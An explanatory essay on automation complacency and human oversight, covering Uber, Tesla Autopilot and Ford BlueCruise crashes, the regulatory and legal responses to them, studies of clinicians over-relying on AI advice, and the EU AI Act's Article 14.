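### The prosecution

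US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether anyone had committed a crime.

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

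Writers often describe Vasquez as a moral crumple zone because she was the only person the criminal courts punished. The description is only partly right. She had no control over the software, the missing colleague or the disabled emergency brakes, but she could have put her phone away, and it was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. It is harder to justify convicting her without charging the company, which had caught 18 other operators using their phones and still seldom checked its cameras.

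## Driver-assistance crashes: driver misuse or predictable use?

Uber paid its operator to watch the road, trained her for the job and could dismiss her for using a phone. People who buy a car with a driver-assistance system take on much the same job without training or an employer. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that never needs a driver).

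When such a driver stops watching and the car crashes, the maker can say that the manual told drivers to pay attention. The victims can reply that the maker knew many drivers wouldn't. Both may be right, since a driver's misuse and a designer's abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, can contribute to the same crash. US safety agencies call wrong use that a maker could have expected "foreseeable misuse", and they want makers to design against it.

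### The early Autopilot crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S went under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for automatic steering combined with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the truck driver failed to give way, and Brown failed to react because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB also said that Autopilot's design contributed to his over-reliance by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

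Tesla's cars monitored a driver's attention by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. On Brown's last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected that force for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a later report on two Ford crashes. Tesla also let him use Autopilot on a highway that other vehicles could cross, which was outside the system's intended environment. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway", according to Good Morning America. Tesla replied that it would continue to be "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot did not make a car fully self-driving, according to Fortune (2017).

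In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other makers to stop drivers from using these systems in unsuitable conditions, and to find a better way of telling whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla had still not formally responded 882 days later, according to Duffy (2020). Meanwhile, the NTSB had investigated more Autopilot crashes:

- In Culver City, California, in 2018, nobody was hurt. The NTSB cited the driver's inattention and over-reliance, and a design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task", Fortune (2019) reported.
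- In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X into a highway barrier while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. He died. The NTSB found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency".
- In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a fatal crash closely resembled the one at Williston. Sumwalt again cited both over-reliance and Autopilot's design, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020).

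By 2019 Tesla could not call driver inattention a surprise, as it perhaps could have in Brown's case, because the NTSB had described the problem and asked for specific changes two years earlier. This does not excuse the driver in Mountain View, who should have known not to play a game at highway speed even without a better monitoring system.

### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, also investigated the Williston crash. According to AgriNews (2023), the agency criticised Tesla's marketing but closed the investigation without asking for a recall. It opened another in 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, and conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

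NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, because Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or because they couldn't tell what had happened. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

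For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. Investigators also had data on drivers' reactions in 135 crashes, and in 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

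Drivers crashed in this way even though they had passed Tesla's own attention check. This is stronger evidence against the design than the number of crashes, because it shows that drivers could pass the check without watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers with a system they could use so freely.

Autopilot also discouraged drivers from steering by resisting their adjustments and then switching its own steering off. Competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Some of these drivers may have been inattentive, but they were also mistaken about what the car was doing, and the design made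 that mistake easy.

NHTSA's figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The figures therefore can't show how often Autopilot users looked away, or whether those users crashed more often than other drivers.

Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it.

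By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many drivers watch the road. And 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because that would require knowing how far the cars had travelled before and after it.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Tesla system that can follow a route through city streets but still requires a driver to watch the road. In March 2026 it expanded the investigation to about 3.2 million cars (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it.

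### How a Florida jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

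In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mainly responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

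The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla argues that McGee's negligence caused the crash and that the car had no defect, CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. Tesla also objected to jurors hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Electrek thinks the judge was right to reject that objection, because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature.

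Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. If that limit were based only on the compensation Tesla owes, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. The Chamber objects to making companies liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry.

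The Washington Legal Foundation confuses how much of the harm a company caused with how badly the company behaved. A company can be one-third responsible for a death and still have knowingly ignored a danger. The NTSB's 2017 recommendations are evidence that Tesla knew of the danger before the Key Largo crash. But NHTSA, the agency with the power to act, had looked at Autopilot by then and had not sought a recall. Tesla can reasonably say that the design therefore looked acceptable at the time.

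The Chamber has a fair point that a maker can't know which optional safeguards a jury will later demand. That defence is weaker for a company whose safeguards fell short of its competitors', as NHTSA found Tesla's did, although NHTSA made that comparison years after the crash.

### Ford's BlueCruise

Tesla's weak driver monitoring does not seem to be the whole problem, because crashes have also happened with a system that monitors drivers better. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on selected highways and tracks drivers' eyes with a camera. In 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it were in crashes that killed three people within ten days.

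On the night of 24 February, a Ford with driver assistance was travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit, and another driver had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver could have seen it for about 12 seconds before the crash, but he was looking at his car's screen for directions to a charging station. The NTSB found that he looked at the road three times in the last five seconds, for a total of one second.

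The car had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds. But each brief glance at the road between warnings reset the timer, so he could look at the screen most of the time without setting off another warning. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds.

The other crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in Philadelphia. A Mach-E traveling at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and had probably been using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking ahead, but investigators found that it would have done so even if she had been looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel.

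The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction to over-reliance on the automation. In San Antonio, as in the Uber case, the camera footage shows that the driver checked the road far too little, but not that the automation was the reason. The NTSB bases that link on road studies in which drivers did more secondary tasks, and looked away for longer, with a Level 2 system than without one. The Philadelphia crash is much weaker evidence for the link, because a driver who had been drinking and was using her phone at 3 a.m. might well have crashed an ordinary car.

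Ford's part in the formal causes is smaller than one might expect from the report. For San Antonio, the NTSB lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, but not the timer that short glances could reset. The timer does appear among the findings, and the NTSB asked Ford to change it. For Philadelphia, the NTSB lists Ford's failure to connect BlueCruise properly to the feature that limits speed, though even with that feature on, a driver could choose to go 20 mph over the limit.

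The San Antonio driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he understood how BlueCruise worked. A clearer manual probably would not have helped him. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about warnings in general and recommended designs that keep the driver involved, such as steering that the driver and the car share.

Ford can fairly reply that it had already adopted two safeguards the NTSB had urged other companies to adopt, and that two independent testers rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. The crashes suggest that the best practice of the time still left an obvious gap, but they do not show that BlueCruise was as permissive as Autopilot.

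### Crashes that inattention may not explain

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* also names Autopilot.

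The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, a preliminary report released on 15 July 2026, states that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30-mph limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, gave the same account on social media, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

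The Katy crash is a poor example of automation complacency, because over-reliance alone doesn't explain why the accelerator was pressed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web summarises its report as finding that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The driver may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, or pressed it on purpose. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", and he faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck. The crash also raises the question of why a car with cameras and a map should allow full acceleration towards a house, but that question applies to cars without driver assistance too.

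Two crashes from October 2025 raise a different possibility, that the car stopped when it should have kept going. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes a Tesla that stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m., and another that stopped in the centre lane of a Florida interstate at night. Other vehicles hit them, and people died in both crashes. If the software stopped these cars, an attentive driver might have had only seconds to get moving again.

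Electrek matched the crashes to partly redacted reports that suggest a driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A driver can switch the system off and brake to a stop in that time, so the reports can't establish whether the software or the driver stopped the car.

### Selling a system that needs constant supervision

A driver-assistance system is most valuable to a buyer who can stop paying attention, but the maker may not promise that. Someone who watches the road as closely as before gets some rest from steering but no free time. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to imply that drivers can pay less attention than the manual requires, and to keep warnings infrequent, since frequent ones annoy customers.

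NHTSA wrote that the name "Autopilot" evokes drivers who are not in control, whereas competitors tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's defenders could point out that pilots have to supervise a real autopilot, but few car buyers have flown with one, and trained pilots also fail to monitor theirs.

Advertising can imply more capability than the product's name does. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which relays a *New York Times* report, describes how Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called FSD "a guardian angel for you". It also mentions a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and credits her Tesla with avoiding a pedestrian. She may well be safer with the system than without it on the same journey. But she is less able than most people to catch its mistakes, and the overall risk may increase if she makes journeys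 she would otherwise avoid because she has it.

A 2024 survey cited by the NTSB provides better evidence that manufacturers influence drivers' expectations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, asked owners of three manufacturers' cars whether they were comfortable treating their driver-assistance systems as fully self-driving. The share who said yes ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Marketing and design probably explain part of that difference, but people who want a self-driving car may also choose the brand that seems to offer one.

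Another study in the NTSB's report recorded drivers using systems that required their hands on the wheel. On average, they received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles. A manufacturer can hardly call departures from its instructions unexpected when they happen that often. However, drivers can watch the road with their hands off the wheel, so the figure doesn't measure inattention directly.

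*Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group, ran the survey, and the Italian brake maker Brembo paid for it. Thirty per cent of respondents named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do.

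The survey results are opinions rather than crash data, and Brembo sells parts to the car industry. The survey also combined "misunderstanding" and "misuse" in one answer, so its results don't separate drivers who misunderstood the car because they believed an advertisement, for which the company may share the blame, from drivers who knew the car's limits and watched a film anyway.

The way courts divide damages affects what companies spend on safeguards. A maker that expects to pay a third of the harm from each crash saves money by leaving out any safeguard that costs more than a third of the harm it would prevent, even if the safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but they can also raise the maker's total payment above the whole harm. If the $42.6 million in compensation represents Tesla's 33%, the jury valued the whole harm at about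 $129 million, and Tesla would pay nearly twice that, including punitive damages. A penalty of that size makes economic sense only if many similar victims never sue or never win.

Carscoops writes that liability in a Level 2 crash rests solely on the driver. The Miami jury disagreed, and if its verdict stands, companies will have a stronger financial reason to assume that customers will look away from the road.

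### The makers' defence and the crash rates

Makers can also argue that people should judge these systems by all the crashes they cause and prevent, rather than by a few terrible ones. This is a good argument in principle, because if a system prevents ten deaths for each one that an inattentive driver causes with it, banning it would lead to more deaths.

Tesla publishes crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot technology. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually expresses these rates as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device fires. Only about 18% of police-reported crashes in the US involve an airbag firing. A company that compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would look more than five times safer for that reason alone. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car may have no mobile signal or the impact may break its antenna.

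Comparing the same company's cars with the system on and off avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't account for the difference in roads. In the table's made-up example, the system has no effect on safety. Every car crashes 0.25 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles on city streets, but people use the system mostly on highways.

| | Miles on highways | Miles on city streets | Crashes per million miles |
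|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| System off | 30% | 70% | 0.775 |

The system looks 2.4 times safer even though it does nothing. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of road and similar drivers, cars, weather and times of day. It would also have to count crashes that happen just after the driver takes over, since the system may have caused the emergency.

Critics can also mislead with crash counts. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total from all makers, while the next highest company reported 99. But the NTSB points out that Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically and many others don't. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators called about a month afterwards.

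Automatic reporting doesn't account for the whole difference. About 17% of Tesla's reports, or roughly 415, came from other sources, which is four times as many as any other company reported in total. But nobody can calculate risk from these counts without knowing how many miles people drove with each system. NHTSA therefore based its case for the recall partly on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

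Even a reliable and favourable crash rate would not settle whether a maker was at fault. A company could sell a system that halves crashes and still be to blame for a crash it could have prevented cheaply, for example by changing a timer that resets whenever the driver glances at the road for less than half a second.

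## Can clinicians catch the errors of an AI adviser?

Hospitals often introduce AI on the understanding that a doctor or nurse will catch its mistakes. Clinicians seem better placed to do this than drivers watching a car that steers itself, because they usually have minutes rather than seconds to decide and can consult the patient's scans and records. But they still have to notice that the advice is wrong, and since the early 2000s researchers have been testing how often they do.

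### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Some early studies used a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The reader then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested what readers did when the program missed a cancer. They gave 20 practising readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and chose the cases so that the program failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. It marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine. Another 19 readers later judged the same films without the program.

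Readers without the program recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers, and readers with it recalled 21%. For cancers with marks in the wrong places, the figures were 66% and 53%. Readers with the program did somewhat better on healthy women whose films had no marks, clearing 94% of them, compared with 88% for readers without it.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The cancers that the program marked correctly offer a rough check on whether the groups were comparable. A correct mark should not make anyone miss a cancer, yet readers with the program found 81% of these and readers without it found 90%. That difference may be chance, or the readers with the program may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would account for part of the larger gap on unmarked cancers.

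The readers also had some reason to trust a film without marks. All 20 had used the program in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked films showing cancer and six to 11 from healthy women. An unmarked film therefore had at most a 25% chance of showing cancer. In the new set the chance was 33%, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do worse. The earlier trial had found no significant effect of the program on readers' overall accuracy, so the fall to 21% shows what can happen when such an aid fails, not its usual effect.

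### Doctors and nurses with current AI

Modern systems recommend a diagnosis or treatment and often give reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one such system with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the system's choice with passages from guidelines or textbooks, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could change their own answer. The table, calculated from the published counts, separates the questions the system got right from those it got wrong.

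| System's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Wrong advice led physicians to abandon a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. When they judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem that the usual definition of automation bias doesn't quite cover, because the physicians did look at the evidence. A passage about the right disease or drug persuaded them even though it did not establish the answer.

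The experiment may understate the danger in a clinic, because the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred particularly strongly to AI explanations they saw first. Some of the overall gain in the experiment may also have come from the physicians considering each question twice.

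Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the suggestions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

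Physicians given only error-free AI suggestions chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without flawed suggestions, it got only about 62% of the flawed ones right. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't establish whether bad advice was worse than none. There was also no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

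*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall (2025)* does include clinicians working alone. They chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions from another group, accuracy was 55%. Withholding them also led to more false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was there. Some may have assumed that no prediction meant nothing was wrong, as the mammogram readers seem to have done.

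Nurses face the same difficulty. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones sharply reduced it, according to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders. Nearly all the participants were students, so the study is weak evidence about experienced nurses.

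Experience seems to help clinicians catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms that came with suggested ratings. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, which is probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

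*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion. That deference is more dangerous when the advice comes from software, because the same error can mislead clinicians in every hospital that uses it.

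An AI adviser can also omit something important while answering the question correctly. Shin gave language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated sign of serious illness, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. The models nearly always mentioned the second problem when asked to report everything significant, but GPT-4o mentioned it in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. GPT-4o is now an old model, and others did better. But a clinician who reads a competent account of the nodule has little reason to suspect that something is missing.

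### Bad advice that physicians improved

Physicians don't always follow poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system found similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

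The researchers therefore tested the system on six complex cases, for which five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each of the 228 American critical care physicians treated four to six of these patients, with AI advice on all but one. Without the advice, they chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so 56.3% of the time, although they would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it.

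The rise from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. But it shows that physicians can receive mostly poor advice without making worse decisions on average. Many adjusted the recommendation, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one reported feeling "like someone else was watching over me".

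These physicians still showed automation bias. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they worked alone, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. They may have done better overall than the dermatology physicians because they could accept part of the advice, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't allow. It may also have helped that they were specialists making a kind of decision they faced at work, and that the advice came without plausible-looking citations.

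### Whether the advice is worth having

An AI adviser can make physicians more accurate overall even if its wrong advice causes some mistakes. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gained a net 104 right answers on questions the system got right and lost 17 on those it got wrong. If they kept responding in the same way, the system would make them less accurate overall only if it was wrong more than about 47% of the time. At its actual error rate of 12.5%, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so the advice prevented more harm than it caused unless each new mistake was about five times as harmful as each one prevented.

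The system alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 83% for physicians who had seen its answers, which is a less comfortable result for human oversight. The physicians kept 31 right answers when the system was wrong, but ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when it was right.

Other studies have found a similar gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium (2026)* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with AI outperformed those with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

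These comparisons favour the machine because someone has already written up the relevant facts about the patient. The dermatology researchers also used only questions for which their system had found enough material to answer. In the sepsis experiment, where the cases were difficult and the model was weak, the physicians did much better than the system would have alone. Letting clinicians overrule AI is therefore most valuable when they have knowledge that it lacks, and can reduce accuracy in other cases.

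The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those in most of these studies and should give wrong advice less often, which makes the net benefit larger. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, since people often missed rare failures in the experiments that tested them.

### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

Clinicians can compensate for a machine's mistakes only if they keep the skill to do the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to find growths in the bowel. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the examinations. Once the centres had AI, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used it.

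The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This six-percentage-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The fall in adenoma detection could still have a cause other than lost skill. The two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison centres that continued without AI. The centres also became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors with less time per patient might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI.

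The results with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since AI was meant to help them find more, either the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill, and Bainbridge's argument about faded skills implies that the loss would be gradual. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none. The study gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence about how much skill they lose.

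### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively". Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

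Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

None of these duties yet applies to high-risk medical AI. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were not ready.

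### Control, or only responsibility

On paper, Article 14 gives clinicians power as well as responsibility, because it requires the provider to ensure that the overseer can refuse the machine's advice. Whether a clinician can use that power depends on conditions that the Act describes only loosely.

Time is the most obvious thing clinicians need to catch an AI adviser's errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and needs 10 minutes to examine a scan independently. The hospital buys an AI system that drafts the reports, and raises the target to 60 scans a day. The radiologist now has eight minutes for each, and examining all of them independently would take 10 hours. She can still reject any draft, but she no longer has time to check them all for errors. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the EU AI Act could be read to include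 enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

Information is harder to provide than the law implies. A clinician can know that a system is wrong 12% of the time without knowing whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The dermatology physicians could see the system's sources, but some of those sources misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Knowing about automation bias does not protect clinicians much either, judging by the physicians in Pakistan, whose course had taught them to evaluate AI critically.

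A legal power to refuse may also mean little if the employer expects compliance. Scientific American describes how a weak sepsis alert became hospital policy that short-staffed nurses had to carry out. If a nurse follows a wrong alert and the patient is harmed, the hospital can point out that a trained professional was free to overrule the machine, which would make the nurse a moral crumple zone.

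Article 14 can be justified even if clinicians miss some errors. In the sepsis experiment, requiring doctors to follow the recommendation would have cut the share of best treatments from 56% to 32%. Even the dermatology physicians kept nearly two-thirds of their right answers when the system contradicted them. A clinician may also have information the software lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in the record, but could not act on it without a right to refuse the recommendation.

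Regulators could also use the word "effectively" to demand more than a warning and an override button. Morey and her co-authors want developers to test the person and the machine together. One of the researchers explained in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that it is "the joint human-machine capabilities that matter". If the technical standards required such tests, a provider would have to report how often clinicians with a realistic workload caught the system's errors. The maker of a program like the one in the 2004 study would then have to disclose how many unmarked cancers readers found with and without it, and a hospital could see those figures before relying on its radiologists to catch what the program missed.

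## Which remedies reduce missed failures

A hospital that wants its clinicians to catch more of an AI adviser's errors can train the clinicians, change what the software shows them, or change their workload and rules. Airlines, shipping companies and car makers have the same three options. Training should help if missed failures come mainly from operators, but changes to the software, workload or rules should help more if the failures come mainly from the system. Comparing the remedies can't settle the dispute about causes by itself, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. For example, a loud alarm would have alerted the officers of the *Royal Majesty* whether they were careless or badly trained.

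### Practice, instructions and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covers several attempts to make operators monitor better, most of which failed. An extra hour of practice did not reduce how many automation failures people missed. In their model, trust grows with every hour in which a system makes no visible mistake. If that is right, practice with a reliable system could even make monitoring worse. Telling people to verify the automation's output did not help either. The volunteers generally knew already that the automation could be wrong, and the instruction gave them no more time to check it.

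Adding a second crew member did not reduce missed failures. This is more surprising, because two people who missed failures independently would together catch more than either would alone. Crew members may have relied on the same aid, or each may have expected the other to check.

Barry Strauch, who retired from the NTSB, describes a similar problem outside the laboratory in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge. In 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons. Alarms sounded almost at once in a control room in Edmonton, Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators wrongly attributed them to a gap in the flow of oil. They twice ran the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis.

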